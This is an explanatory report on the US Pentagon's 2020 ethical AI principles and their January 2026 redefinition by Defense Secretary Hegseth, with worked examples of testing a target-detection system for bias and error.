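# How the Pentagon redefined "responsible AI" in 2025 and 2026, and what now limits military use of AI models

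## The Pentagon's AI principles before 2025

"Responsible AI" is the US Department of Defense's term for how its personnel should build, buy and use artificial intelligence. From 2020, it referred to five ethical principles. In January 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth redefined it as AI that is objectively truthful and that the military uses securely and lawfully. The department is usually called the Pentagon, after its headquarters, and the Trump administration has called it the Department of War since September 2025.

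Officials counted 378 uses of AI across the department as of February 2026, according to *Artificial Intelligence*, a review by the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress. Maven, a flagship project since 2017, detects objects in imagery and video so that analysts know where to look. Systems like this shaped the early debate. The Associated Press' *Pentagon adopts new ethical principles for using AI in war* (2020), which covered the five principles, gave the example of software that scans aerial imagery for targets.

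### Where the five principles came from

In 2018, the defense secretary asked the Defense Innovation Board, an independent advisory committee led by former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt, for AI principles (Klare, *Pentagon Board Issues AI Guidelines*, 2019). Over 15 months, the board held two public listening sessions at universities and three roundtables with participants including AI researchers, retired generals, human rights lawyers and arms control activists. It also received almost 200 pages of public comments and tested the draft privately in a classified session and a tabletop exercise based on realistic scenarios. The board published its *AI Principles* on 31 October 2019, with five draft principles and twelve recommendations for putting them into practice.

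The board could only make recommendations, and it left the department to decide what to adopt. Its members wrote that the principles should not "restrict the Department's capabilities". They assumed that the law of armed conflict already applied to AI, including its rules on distinguishing civilians from fighters and keeping harm proportionate. They proposed further principles because a lawful system can still have technical failures that nobody foresaw. AI systems are often brittle, they argued, and AI engineers had not yet built up the safety culture that civil and chemical engineering acquired after many accidents.

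The department adopted its version on 21 February 2020 and announced it three days later. The text, which the Pentagon's Joint Artificial Intelligence Center published in JAIC's *A Closer Look*, covers combat and non-combat uses alike:

- Responsible: personnel exercise "appropriate levels of judgment and care" and remain responsible for developing, deploying and using AI.
- Equitable: the department takes deliberate steps to minimize unintended bias, such as a system that makes more mistakes about one group of people than about another.
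- Traceable: the relevant personnel understand the technology and how it came to be. They can audit its methods, its data sources and its design documents.
- Reliable: every system has explicit, well-defined uses. The department tests its safety, security and effectiveness within those uses for as long as the system exists.
- Governable: engineers design systems that can detect and avoid unintended consequences, and operators can disengage or switch off a system that misbehaves.

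Most of the department's changes loosened the board's draft. The draft said people should remain responsible for the outcomes of AI systems as well as their use, but the adopted text omits outcomes. The department also changed "avoid" unintended bias to "minimize" it. The draft singled out "escalatory" behavior, meaning conduct that could widen a conflict, as a reason to shut a system down, while the final version refers only to unintended behavior. However, the department strengthened one requirement. The board asked that technical experts understand a system, and the department extended this to "relevant personnel", which can include commanders or operators.

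None of the five principles contains a number, a threshold or the title of an official who can stop a project. Much of their meaning depends on how "appropriate" is interpreted. Their practical effect depended on how binding the document containing them was and on what the Pentagon set up to implement them.

### What force each kind of document has

Defense Secretary Mark Esper adopted the principles by memorandum. The Department of War's *DoW Issuances Program* (2026) defines the Pentagon's internal instruments. Together with the law above them and the guidance below them, they run roughly as follows, from most to least force:

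- A statute is a law passed by Congress, which the president and the Pentagon must both obey.
- A presidential memorandum is a written order from the president to executive agencies.
- A directive sets policy and assigns responsibilities, without procedures, and normally needs the signature of the secretary or deputy secretary.
- A secretary's memorandum sets policy over the signature of either of those same two people, outside the usual drafting process, so it does not clearly rank below a directive.
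- An instruction sets policy within one field, such as procurement or research, and a senior official such as an under secretary approves it.
- A strategy lays out goals and priorities, and binds people only as far as the instrument that carries it does.
- A toolkit offers guidance and has no authority of its own.

A memorandum differs from a directive more in durability than in rank. Under the 2026 rules, a new directive or instruction takes about 160 working days, including comments from affected offices and a legal review. A secretary can issue a memorandum quickly without this process, and a later secretary can replace it just as quickly. The board was worried about durability in 2019, and its first recommendation was that the department formalize the principles through official policy channels so that they would last.

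### Tenets, pathway and toolkit

On 26 May 2021, fifteen months after the department adopted its AI principles, the deputy secretary of defense signed a memorandum on carrying them out. In it, the Department of Defense (2021) reaffirmed all five principles and set six priority areas, which it called foundational tenets. To illustrate these areas, suppose the Army wants software that finds mobile missile launchers in drone video and flags them for an analyst.

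| Tenet | What the memorandum ordered | What it could mean for the launcher project |
|---|---|---|
| Governance | Structures for oversight and accountability, across the department and within each part of it | A particular official answers for the project's legal and ethical risks |
| Warfighter trust | Training, testing, real-time monitoring and user feedback | The screen shows the analyst how confident the software is about each vehicle |
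| Product and acquisition lifecycle | Tools and policies for managing risk throughout procurement | Engineers return to the list of risks at every stage |
| Requirements validation | Responsible AI as part of the formal requirements for AI systems | The Army's specification limits false identifications as well as setting speed and range |
| Responsible AI ecosystem | Cooperation with allies, universities and industry on shared norms | Allies who use the same video feed learn how the Army tested the software |
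| Workforce | Recruitment and training of people who understand responsible AI | Someone in the program office can challenge the contractor's test results |

The memorandum also created a working council of representatives from across the department and gave it 150 days, until late October 2021, to finish a detailed plan. The plan, the Responsible AI Strategy and Implementation Pathway, came out in 2022. It breaks the six tenets into 64 "lines of effort", each with an organization in charge.

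The Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Officer (CDAO), a title that covers both the officer and the office, was responsible for coordination. The CDAO took over from the Joint Artificial Intelligence Center in 2022 and leads AI policy for the whole department. It writes guidance and provides services such as training, while the military services and defense agencies carry out most of the work with staff and money they must find themselves. One of the first lines of effort to be completed was appointing a responsible AI lead in each of these bodies. A drawback of this split is that the CDAO can advise a service but not run its projects, and GAO still found problems with collaboration and staffing in October 2026. The CDAO reported directly to the deputy secretary until August 2025, when the department moved it down a level to report to the under secretary for research and engineering.

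The pathway's main product for people who build systems was a set of questions in the CDAO's *Responsible AI Toolkit* (2023), released on 14 November 2023. The toolkit covers a project from first idea to retirement and includes more than 70 software tools, most of them open-source. Some questions are labeled "gate", meaning that the team should settle them before moving on. But the toolkit's guide describes the whole process as voluntary, with no legal or policy authority of its own.

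### The launcher project, stage by stage

The Army's team would begin with the intake questions in CDAO's *Overview of RAI Activities Throughout the Product Life Cycle*. The team would list the laws and policies that apply, find a senior owner for the risks, and write down the bounds of intended use. If those bounds were daytime video over desert terrain, with a person reviewing every flag, the software would be a decision-support system, because it proposes targets and a person decides. An autonomous weapon system, once activated, can select and engage targets without further action by an operator. If the Army connected the same software to a missile so that the system could do this, Directive 3000.09, the Pentagon's policy on autonomy in weapons, would apply. The directive's 2023 revision requires plans for consistency with the five principles.

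Next the team turns the need ("find launchers before they move") into technical specifications and writes what the CDAO calls statements of concern. Each is a sentence or two on something that could go wrong, with an estimate of how likely and how serious it is. One obvious concern is that the software will mistake fuel trucks for launchers. Another, which the team can take almost unchanged from the CDAO's samples, is that users will adapt the system to new purposes. For example, analysts in a snowy region might use the desert software. The suggested remedy is to make someone responsible for monitoring how people use the system.

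The third stage deals with errors and data. If the drones film 10,000 vehicles, ten of which are launchers, the software might find nine of the ten and wrongly flag one percent of the rest. That would produce about 100 false alarms, so fewer than one flag in ten would be right. A stricter setting would cut the false alarms but probably miss more launchers. The CDAO asks teams to decide for themselves which kind of error is worse for their mission. It also has them check whether the training images represent the places where the software will run, whether the people who labelled the images introduced biases, and whether AI suits the task at all. These checks give engineers a way to measure whether a system is "equitable". For example, if the training images contain few civilian trucks of a kind common in one region, people there run a higher risk of misidentification.

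If a company supplies the software, the next step is the contract. The CDAO tells buyers to settle usage rights and access for auditing, and to agree with the supplier beforehand on who is responsible for a failure. The software is then tested against bad weather, data that has drifted away from the training set, and deliberate attack, which for this project would include decoys and camouflage. For object-detection software, the toolkit recommends tools that estimate how well the system can judge a given case. The software might measure its own uncertainty, or detect that an image is unlike anything in its training data and pass it to a person without a verdict. The toolkit presents this as part of what "governable" means in practice.

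Before fielding the system, the team tests the software on the hardware soldiers will use, trains the analysts, and sets up a way to report incidents. The CDAO also raises protection for whistleblowers. Once the system is in use, someone watches for declining accuracy and for analysts who have stopped checking the flags, and keeps a procedure ready to switch the system off or return to an earlier version.

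A team that followed the whole toolkit would have turned each of the five principles into tests, documents and duties for particular people, but teams short of time could skip it. The CDAO argued for using it partly because the paperwork would help projects through the legal and security reviews they had to pass anyway.

### General-purpose models and usage policies

Unlike the launcher software, which does one job, a general-purpose language model can do thousands. Its developer first trains it on enormous amounts of text to predict what comes next, then trains it to follow instructions. The same model can summarize intelligence reports, translate intercepted messages, write code or compare plans of attack. Some models also work as agents, which carry out a chain of steps with little supervision. GAO found agentic AI among the military uses it examined.

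Commercial companies such as OpenAI, Google and Anthropic build the leading American models, and the Pentagon buys access to them. A soldier or analyst may type questions into a chat window on a government network, or use another contractor's software that sends requests to the model in the background. In the second case, the user never deals with the model's developer. Work with secret material requires a copy of the model on servers cleared to handle it.

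Language models fit poorly with the principle of reliability, which assumes that a system has "explicit, well-defined uses". The Army can test launcher software on launchers, but nobody can list in advance everything that staff officers will ask a language model. The CDAO later issued a separate toolkit for generative AI, the class of systems that produce text, images and other content. It keeps much of the original toolkit's structure and asks teams to assess the specific project they are using a model for. Such an assessment is more helpful for a project with a defined scope than for a chatbot open to everyone.

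Commercial models also come with a usage policy, the developer's rules on what customers may do with them. It may forbid weapons development or mass surveillance, for example, even where the law would allow them. A developer can write the rules into its contracts, train the model to refuse certain requests, and cut off customers who break the terms.

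## The new definition of responsible AI and when it was made

Hegseth signed the memorandum behind the Pentagon's new definition of responsible AI on 9 January 2026 and gave the definition in a speech on 12 January. People often misdate it to 2025, which is an easy mistake because President Trump reversed federal AI policy that year with an executive order in January and an action plan in July. But over the same months, Pentagon officials were still writing the 2020 principles into their own rules.

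### The White House changes direction

On 23 January 2025, three days after taking office, Trump signed Executive Order 14179, *Removing Barriers to American Leadership in Artificial Intelligence* (Federal Register, 2025). In it, he wrote that American AI must be "free from ideological bias or engineered social agendas". He made it national policy to "sustain and enhance America's global AI dominance" and gave his advisers 180 days to draft an action plan.

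The order had less effect on the Pentagon's principles than its tone might suggest. Trump had already revoked Executive Order 14110, President Biden's October 2023 order on safe and trustworthy AI. In the new order, he told officials to review what agencies had done under Biden's order and to suspend, revise or rescind anything that conflicted with the new policy. The review did not cover the 2020 principles, the 2021 tenets or the 2022 pathway, because they all predate Biden's order. The Responsible AI Toolkit came out two weeks after Biden's order, but it grew out of the pathway.

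Trump also gave the White House budget office 60 days to revise its memoranda on how agencies use and buy AI. Defense officials on a panel covered by Air University agreed that the new versions kept the essential safeguards on responsible use.

The advisers published their AI Action Plan on 23 July 2025. AGORA's archived text, *2025 AI Action Plan* (2025), states that AI bought by the government should reflect truth "rather than social engineering agendas". It recommends that agencies buy large language models only from developers whose systems are "objective and free from top-down ideological bias", and that the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) delete references to diversity, equity and inclusion (DEI) from its guide to managing AI risks. The same day, Trump signed a separate order against ideological bias in the models that federal agencies buy.

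The advisers were milder on defense. They wanted the armed forces to adopt AI aggressively while keeping its use "secure and reliable", as DefenseScoop's *Trump eyes new Pentagon-led ‘proving ground’ in much-anticipated AI action plan* (2025) reported. They conceded that developers often cannot explain why a model gave a particular answer, which makes advanced AI hard to use where lives are at stake. They recommended that the Pentagon work with NIST and the Director of National Intelligence to "continue to refine" its responsible AI frameworks, roadmaps and toolkits.

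The July 2025 plan already included truth and security, two of the three parts of Hegseth's later definition, and endorsed the tools that the Pentagon had built on the 2020 principles. Breaking Defense's *How the Pentagon plays into Trump’s sprawling artificial intelligence ‘Action Plan’* concluded that the responsible AI initiative had survived and had apparently won White House approval, even though Trump had annulled many of Biden's AI directives within weeks of taking office. That approval was fairly weak, since the plan recommends actions but does not order them. Still, the plan gave readers little reason to expect that the Pentagon would redefine "responsible AI" six months later.

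### What Pentagon officials still wrote in 2025

The Department of Defense's Instruction 5400.19, *Public Affairs Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2025), took effect five days after the plan came out. It governs how press officers may use AI for work such as news releases and photographs. One sentence in its policy section repeats the first of the 2020 principles, on judgment and responsibility, almost word for word. The same sentence requires consistency with the secretary's memorandum of February 2020, the deputy secretary's memorandum of May 2021 and the 2022 pathway.

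Sean Parnell, Hegseth's assistant for public affairs, approved the instruction. It cites Executive Order 14179, so its drafters knew about the new White House policy and evidently saw no conflict between it and the old principles. They also kept a version of the check for unintended bias, under which press officers must identify the characteristics of an AI tool's training data, such as "bias, and representativeness," before using the tool.

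However, the instruction covers public affairs and expressly excludes everything else the department does with AI. Instructions also take months to draft, so officials may have written parts of this one under Biden. It shows that a new rule could still cite the 2020 and 2021 memoranda as authority in July 2025, but not how seriously anyone took them in a weapons program.

The CDAO's material also suggests continuity. An organization chart dated 13 February (CDAO, 2025) still listed a responsible AI unit. When the department moved the CDAO under research and engineering in August, the announcement (CDAO, 2025) gave faster adoption of commercial AI as the reason and mentioned no change to the principles. A week later, Plumb and Horowitz (2025) wrote in *Is the Pentagon Slowing Artificial Intelligence Adoption?* that the Trump administration had "embraced" the Pentagon's guardrails, including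 human oversight and accountability. Both had held senior Pentagon posts under Biden, and Plumb had run the CDAO, so they had reasons to stress continuity. But they criticized the administration in that article and still treated its support for the guardrails as common ground.

The office's web page, CDAO's *Responsible AI*, was also based on the 2020 principles in copies saved on 4 September and 16 December 2025. In the December copy, the CDAO wrote that the department does "not develop or deploy AI capabilities unless they are aligned with" those principles. A web page is weaker evidence than an instruction because officials can forget to update it. Trump approved "Department of War" as a secondary title on 5 September, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Realignment of DOD’s Chief Digital and AI Officer (CDAO)* (2025), but the page still used the department's old name in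 December.

No known Pentagon document from 2025 revises or withdraws the five principles. The department publishes only some of its many directives, instructions and memoranda, so a narrow or unpublished change could have gone unnoticed. But a public repeal would have seemed inconsistent with Parnell's instruction and the CDAO's web page.

By the autumn, though, the department was preparing a new strategy. Emil Michael, the under secretary for research and engineering, took charge of the CDAO in August. A month later he was spending up to half his time rethinking how the department deploys AI, according to Defense One's *Pentagon CTO wants AI on every desktop in 6 to 9 months* (2025). On 8 December, DefenseScoop (2025) described an ambitious plan, which the administration had not yet launched, to give users direct access to commercial AI.

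### The written orders of 9 January 2026

Hegseth signed three memoranda on 9 January 2026, one each on AI strategy, the department's main data platform and its innovation offices, according to Holland & Knight's *Department of War's Artificial Intelligence-First Agenda* (2026). The AI strategy is stamped "JAN - 9 2026" (Department of War, 2026). The control numbers at the top, which Pentagon offices use to track paperwork, end in "-25", so staff probably opened the file in 2025. This may be another source of the wrong date. GovCIO Media's *Hegseth Unveils ‘Wartime Footing’ for Military AI in Strategy Document* dates the signing too late, to 12 January, the day of the speech.

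Most of the six-page document is about speed. Hegseth ordered seven showcase projects, wider access to data and computing power, and a board that can waive requirements not set by law. Responsible AI is the last of seven "acceleration expectations", in a four-sentence paragraph headed "Out with Utopian Idealism, In with Hard-Nosed Realism".

In the opening sentence, Hegseth wrote that DEI and social ideology have no place in the department, so its personnel must not use models with "ideological 'tuning'" that interferes with objectively truthful answers to user prompts. Tuning is the stage of training at which a developer rewards some kinds of answer and discourages others. Every commercial chatbot goes through it, so the ban depends on which tuning counts as ideological. The memorandum has no definition or example of ideological tuning. Because the ban refers to user prompts, it fits language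 models and other systems that people question in words, but not the Army's launcher detector from the earlier example, which takes in video. The 2020 principles applied to both kinds of system.

In the next sentence, Hegseth wrote that the department must also use models "free from usage policy constraints that may limit lawful military applications". The word "may" makes this requirement broad. If a developer's usage policy forbids customers to design weapons with its model, the model fails the test, because weapons design is lawful work for the Pentagon. It fails even if the office buying it only wants to summarize budget documents. A model whose policy bans planning attacks against civilians would pass, because the law already forbids such attacks. Read literally, though, the sentence requires the department to use unrestricted models but doesn't forbid it to use restricted ones as well.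 Hegseth was blunter in the speech, where he ruled out any model that "won't allow you to fight wars".

Hegseth then attached two orders with deadlines:

- The CDAO had 90 days, until 9 April 2026, to establish benchmarks for model objectivity as "a primary procurement criterion".
- The under secretary for acquisition and sustainment had 180 days, until 8 July 2026, to put standard "any lawful use" language into any contract through which the department buys AI services.

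The objectivity benchmark is one primary criterion among others. Elsewhere in the memorandum, Hegseth used almost the same phrase for a vendor's ability to deliver its newest model within 30 days of public release. The memorandum contains no rule for choosing between a company that offers a newer model and one that scores better on objectivity.

The contract order is broader than the sentence on tuning because it applies to "any" contract for AI services. It could cover a language model, image-recognition software or a contractor that quietly passes soldiers' requests to someone else's model. Hegseth did not say whether officials had to add the clause to existing contracts or only to new ones.

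In the last sentence, Hegseth told the CDAO to make sure that all existing AI policy guidance "aligns with the directives laid out in this memorandum". This is the only part that concerns the older documents, and it is the vaguest, with no deadline and no list of what to change. Hegseth did not name the 2020 principles or the 2021 tenets anywhere in the memorandum, or state that he was cancelling them. It is unclear whether "guidance" includes the 2020 principles, which a defense secretary adopted by memorandum, or only lesser material such as the toolkit.

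### The spoken definition of 12 January

Hegseth gave the definition three days later, in a speech at SpaceX's Starbase site in Texas. In the official transcript, the Department of War's *Remarks by Secretary of War Pete Hegseth at SpaceX*, responsible AI is the fifth of six topics under new rules for AI. Hegseth said he wanted to clarify the term. He declared that the days of "equitable AI" were over, along with other ideas from DEI and social justice that, in his view, limited the department's use of the technology and confused people about it. "Effective immediately", responsible AI would mean "objectively truthful AI capabilities" that the department employs "securely and within the laws governing the activities of the department".

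A few sentences later, he said the department would judge models "on this standard alone": factually accurate, mission relevant and "without ideological constraints that limit lawful military applications". This second formula differs in content from the definition, though he seems to have treated it as a restatement.

| | Memorandum paragraph, 9 January | Definition, 12 January | Test for models, 12 January |
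|---|---|---|---|
| Truth | No ideological tuning that interferes with truthful answers | AI is "objectively truthful" | Models are "factually accurate" |
| Security | Not mentioned | The department employs AI "securely" | Not mentioned |
| Law | Developers' usage policies must not limit lawful uses | The department stays within the laws that govern it | Ideological constraints must not limit lawful uses |
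| Relevance to the mission | Not mentioned | Not mentioned | Required |
| Who must act | The CDAO and the under secretary for acquisition, by set dates | Nobody named | Nobody named |

The row on law matters most. The definition bars the Pentagon from using AI for illegal purposes, while the other two texts bar the developer from withholding a use that the law permits. These rules are compatible, but the definition protects civilians in a war zone, and the contract order protects a commander whose supplier objects to a lawful mission. Of the two protections described in this paragraph, only the commander's is backed by a written order and a deadline.

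Similarly, the memorandum contains scattered references to secure data centers and security guidelines, but Hegseth made security part of responsible AI only in the speech.

### What follows from a definition that exists only in speech

Hegseth runs the department, so his subordinates do not need a numbered document to take his words seriously. His staff posted the transcript, and Lopez quoted the definition in full in an official news story, *War Department 'SWAT Team' Removes Barriers to Efficient AI Development*. An official who wanted to know what the secretary meant by the paragraph in the memorandum would reasonably start with that definition.

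But the Pentagon does not make policy through speeches. The press release issued the same day, the Department of War's *War Department Launches AI Acceleration Strategy to Secure American Military AI Dominance*, includes a promise to "eradicate woke DEI from our AI capabilities" but no definition of responsible AI. A shorter notice, the Department of War's *Release of the War Department's AI Acceleration Strategy*, describes the desired AI systems only as "objective and mission-focused".

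A contracting officer can insert an "any lawful use" clause and cite the memorandum if the supplier objects. If the officer wanted to reject a model as insufficiently secure, the spoken definition would be a poor authority, and the Pentagon's existing cybersecurity rules would be a much better one. The CDAO's staff also have a problem when they revise old guidance, because Hegseth told them to align it with the memorandum, which does not contain the definition.

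The speech was also looser than the memorandum on other points. Hegseth called the board that waives requirements a "barrier removal SWAT team" and gave the CDAO 30 days to define measures of deployment speed, a deadline that is missing from the written order. These differences are a reason for caution about relying on the definition's exact wording. Hegseth may have chosen "truthful", "securely" and "within the laws" for their precise legal meaning, or a speechwriter may have been summarizing the policy.

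The Army's launcher team had been checking that its training images included enough local civilian trucks, to make the system equitable. By February 2026, Hegseth had declared equitable AI over, but he had put nothing in writing that told the team to stop. The check also makes the software more accurate, which he wanted. A confidentManager could therefore continue it as accuracy testing, though a nervous one might drop it because Hegseth had said in the same speech that people who want to block progress "can work somewhere else".

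### The Pentagon's reasons

Hegseth's main argument was that the Pentagon was moving too slowly. He said that adversaries were already running a "wartime arms race" while the Pentagon held a "peacetime science fair". He said the department had added "layer upon layer" of committees that coordinated but never decided, and that delay also harms soldiers, who go into combat with worse tools than they could have had. In the memorandum, he stated as a rule that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment". Alignment here means how closely a model's behavior matches what its developers and users intend. Michael made a similar point to reporters in January, saying that the department had "historically not deployed AI to its full potential".

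Truthfulness matters more when many people use the same models. In December 2025 the department launched GenAI.mil, a site that gives its staff access to commercial models. More than 800,000 people had used it by 9 January, the defense official Jake Glassman said at a GovCIO Media conference, and Hegseth planned to reach all three million personnel. If a developer has trained a model to soften or skew certain answers, the same distortion can reach analysts and planners across the whole force at once. An officer who asks about an enemy's ethnic militias or a local population's likely reaction needs the best available answer, even if it is uncomfortable.

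The memorandum implies an argument against companies' usage policies that Hegseth did not spell out in January. The argument is that Congress, the courts and military lawyers already decide what the armed forces may do, so a company that adds its own prohibitions is making defense policy without having been elected, and it can change its terms whenever it likes. The practical worry is that a unit could plan an operation around a model and then find partway through that the supplier forbids the next step. Someone who distrusts the current administration can still accept much of this argument, because it would also apply to a company that disliked a future president's wars.

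None of these reasons shows that the 2020 principles slowed the Pentagon down. Plumb and Horowitz agreed with the administration that the race with China depends on adoption, and they too wanted the Pentagon to move faster. But they blamed a "false dichotomy" between rapid adoption and responsible use. They saw the main obstacles as promising pilot projects that never grew, slow budgeting and a mistaken belief that the department lacked guardrails. They wrote five months before Hegseth's speech, so they were not replying to him, but their diagnosis conflicts with his. If they are right, a looser definition removes only a minor obstacle.

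### First criticisms

Defense One's *Grok is in, ethics are out in Pentagon’s new AI-acceleration strategy* (2026), an early criticism from the trade press, objected that Hegseth had not mentioned the ethical use of AI, and the word "ethical" does not appear in the memorandum. The article also argued that "any lawful use" weakens the limits on AI, because the military would hold AI to the same legal standard as any other use of force, without the extra requirement of "meaningful human control" over autonomous weapons. But Hegseth did not rescind that requirement, so commanders might interpret it differently or ignore it.

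The point about confusion is good and also applies to the 2020 principles. Two details in the article need correcting. "Meaningful human control" is a phrase from the international debate about autonomous weapons, but the Pentagon's own Directive 3000.09 refers to appropriate levels of human judgment. The article also assigns the contract order to the under secretary for research and engineering, but Hegseth gave it to the under secretary for acquisition and sustainment.

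Defense One also objected that a promise to obey the law reassures people only if they trust the government to interpret it. The article cited lawmakers who doubted that the administration understood or followed the law, for instance when it attacked unarmed boats.

In the same speech, Hegseth made the truthfulness standard look less neutral by announcing that Grok, the chatbot from Elon Musk's company xAI, would join GenAI.mil later that month. Bloomberg Government's *Hegseth Slams Risk-Averse Defense Culture in Starbase Visit* (2026) reported that the announcement came despite a global backlash against Grok for letting users create sexualized images, including images of children. Defense One added that Grok was known for a partisan and even Nazi slant. Hegseth did not explain how Grok would fare under a ban on ideological tuning, and the objectivity benchmark that might have settled the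 question did not yet exist.

Defense specialists mostly welcomed the strategy, though they paid more attention to its reorganization of offices than to the definition. In Air & Space Forces Magazine's *What to Watch as Pentagon Implements AI, Innovation Reforms*, Mike Brown, a former head of the Pentagon's Defense Innovation Unit, said he was "very enthused" about the combined reforms. Bryan Clark of the Hudson Institute, a think tank, also liked treating AI as a basic technology like electricity. But he asked how the military would check that a model's results are useful and accurate, and whether that would require separate testing before anyone used them to make decisions. In the same memorandum that required truthful AI, Hegseth listed testing and evaluation among the areas where the department must eliminate "blockers".

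Lawyers at Holland & Knight expected the new contract language to conflict with the safety guardrails and acceptable-use policies that AI companies commonly apply to all customers. They suggested that some companies might need separate versions of their product for the military and for everyone else.

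## Which of the five earlier principles were dropped

Hegseth rejected one of the five 2020 principles by name when he said in his speech that the days of "equitable AI" were gone. He redefined "responsible". He did not mention the other three principles, and he did not rescind any of the five in writing.

A principle that the secretary stops mentioning is still valid policy, because the memorandum that adopted it still stands. Officials must follow it and can cite it as authority until a secretary rescinds it. But it can lose most of its influence if managers stop asking for the work it requires.

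| 2020 principle | What Hegseth did with it in January 2026 | What the new definition and test for models keep of it |
|---|---|---|
| Responsible | Kept the word and replaced the meaning; did not mention judgment and care | The department must stay within the law |
| Equitable | Rejected it in the speech; did not name it in the memorandum | Nothing directly, though very uneven errors may make a model inaccurate |
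| Traceable | Did not mention it | Nothing |
| Reliable | Did not mention it | Models must be factually accurate and relevant to the mission, and the department must use AI securely |
| Governable | Did not mention it | Nothing |

In October 2026, GAO still defined responsible AI as the Pentagon's approach to AI that "implements DOD AI Ethical Principles". Its auditors described the January 2026 memorandum as the latest in a series of guidance documents. GAO doesn't make Pentagon policy, but its staff had interviewed CDAO officials, so this is good evidence that the department had not formally withdrawn the principles. Those officials said they planned to write new AI policy or adjust what exists, so the principles could still change.

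There is weaker evidence that the principles were dropped. The Department of Defense's 2020 announcement, *DOD Adopts Ethical Principles for Artificial Intelligence*, now has a banner that places it in a "historical collection" and warns that some information may be outdated. But the banner is a label for old web pages and doesn't repeal the principles.

Projects may also be able to avoid a principle that remains in force. Hegseth's board for waiving non-statutory requirements could presumably excuse a project from any of the five, since they come from a secretary's memorandum. *Governance as a “Blocker”*, a legal commentary on the strategy, describes the wider effect as turning governance "from a baseline into a negotiable exception". But the board cannot waive statutes, including Section 1533 of the annual defense act, which according to Lawfare directs the department to create a framework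 for assessing AI that includes "compliance with ethical principles".

### What "equitable" meant

The Defense Innovation Board's *DIB AI Principles supporting document*, which accompanied the 2019 draft, explains why the board avoided the more common word "fair". The military doesn't want fair fights, the board wrote, because an unfair advantage deters enemies from starting a fight. The board expected the principle to matter more outside combat, for example in software that helps choose whom to promote. It also wrote that "not all bias is bad", since a targeting system should be biased toward enemy fighters and away from civilians. The principle concerned only unintended bias.

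The board's draft of the principle covered only bias that would "inadvertently cause harm to persons". The department left those words out when it adopted the principle, so the final version also covers systems that work badly on certain objects or in certain weather. The Brennan Center, a law and policy institute, notes that Maven's algorithms reportedly identified tanks correctly about 60 percent of the time in good weather in 2024 but only 30 percent in snow. Under the 2020 wording, teams were supposed to look for this kind of unevenness, which has nothing to do with diversity policy.

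Officials explained the principle in similar terms when they announced it. According to Nextgov's *DOD releases first AI ethics principles* (2020), Dana Deasy, then the Pentagon's chief information officer, told reporters that data can introduce unintended bias, so the department had to consider where its data came from and how people had used it before.

### How an average can hide unequal errors

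Suppose the Army tests its launcher detector on 1,000 civilian vehicles. Most are of a type that appears often in the training images, and the rest are a local make of truck that rarely appears in them.

| Vehicle type | Vehicles tested | Wrongly flagged as launchers | Error rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Familiar | 900 | 18 | 2% |
| Unfamiliar | 100 | 20 | 20% |
| All | 1,000 | 38 | 3.8% |

Someone driving the unfamiliar truck is ten times as likely to be wrongly flagged, and a tenth of the vehicles produce more than half of the false alarms. A test report that contained only the last row would look reassuring because it would omit this difference. The 3.8 percent also depends on the mix of traffic in the test. In a district where half the vehicles are unfamiliar, the same software would wrongly flag 11 percent of all vehicles.

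Engineers who try only to improve the average can make this worse. Suppose they retrain the detector and its error rate falls to 1 percent on familiar vehicles but rises to 25 percent on unfamiliar ones. It now makes 34 mistakes instead of 38, so the overall error rate falls to 3.4 percent, but the people already at greatest risk face more false alarms.

The problem is also easy to miss in a small sample. If the testers had included only ten unfamiliar trucks, software with a true error rate of 20 percent would have had about an 11 percent chance of flagging none of them. To find the fault reliably, someone has to suspect that the group matters, collect enough examples and report its results separately. Under the 2020 principle, the Pentagon was supposed to take "deliberate steps" of this kind.

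Under the new definition, a team can still take these steps as part of accuracy testing, but a manager can also address accuracy by reporting only the 3.8 percent figure.

*Ethics for an Automated Army* describes a medical project in which the check was useful. A team was developing software to examine x-rays, and ethical guidelines helped the team realize that the system could deny critical care to patients with certain rare conditions. The team therefore tested the model on rare classes of image. Overall accuracy would have revealed little about these patients, because rare conditions barely affect an average.

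### Two kinds of bias

"Bias" here can mean a statistical problem, where a system is wrong more often for some cases than for others, or its errors for some cases lean in a particular direction. It can also mean social injustice, where a system treats people unfairly, even if its predictions are accurate.

Promotion software can be unjust without having a statistical fault. If developers train it on past decisions, it may become very good at predicting whom earlier promotion boards would have chosen, and repeat any prejudice those boards had. Testing it against the historical record wouldn't expose the prejudice, since the record contains it. The Defense Innovation Board cited an experimental recruiting model that Amazon abandoned. The model favored men, apparently because men had sent in most of the ten years of applications it learned from. The tanks in snow are an example of the reverse,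 a statistical fault that does no one an injustice.

One can reasonably argue for dropping a principle that covers both statistical errors and fair treatment. Engineers correcting error rates need different rules from personnel officials deciding what makes promotions fair, and a political dispute about fairness can hold up work on the errors. The board accepted that fairness sometimes means ignoring a person's group and sometimes means taking it into account. The adopted principle gives no way to choose between the two, so Hegseth's complaint that equitable AI confuses people has some basis. His supporters could add that good accuracy testing should catch the statistical errors, and that existing law deals with much of the fairness problem.

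One of the board's own examples partly supports this last point. In 2016, a judge in Idaho ruled that the state had violated due process by using an automated tool to set disability benefits. The tool had flawed data and statistical errors, and it gave disproportionate results for different populations. The judge did not need an AI principle to reach that decision, but it came after the state had used the tool on people who depended on the benefits. Under the principle, teams are supposed to look for such faults before they use a tool.

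The launcher example is the main counterargument, because ordinary accuracy testing can miss a serious fault or even give a system a better score for it. The principle applied only to unintended bias, so it still left commanders free to favor some targets over others. The replacement standard is also ambiguous. The board had warned that every AI system reflects somebody's choice of data and measures, and that "continual emphasis on complete objectivity is misleading".

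On balance, the confusion is a good reason to split the principle in two, but not to discard both halves. Hegseth could have dropped the social aim and still ordered testers to report error rates separately for each kind of vehicle, terrain and weather. That would have served the accuracy he asked for and protected both soldiers in the snow and civilians in unfamiliar trucks.

### What the other four principles prevent

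A system can be truthful, secure and lawful and still fail in ways that the other principles address.

**Traceable.** Suppose the detector flags a fuel truck, an analyst accepts the flag and a strike kills the driver. Traceability means that investigators have records of which version of the software was running, which images it was trained on and who last changed its settings. The Defense Innovation Board suggested a datasheet for each dataset, listing who collected the data, when, on what assumptions and for which uses. It also wanted logs of who used a system and for what purpose, which would reveal that analysts had moved a desert system to a snowy region. For systems that keep learning after deployment, it proposed regular automatic tests with hypothetical cases, so that engineers could see when the behavior changed. The new definition doesn't require any such records, and without them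 a unit may never find the cause of an error and may repeat it.

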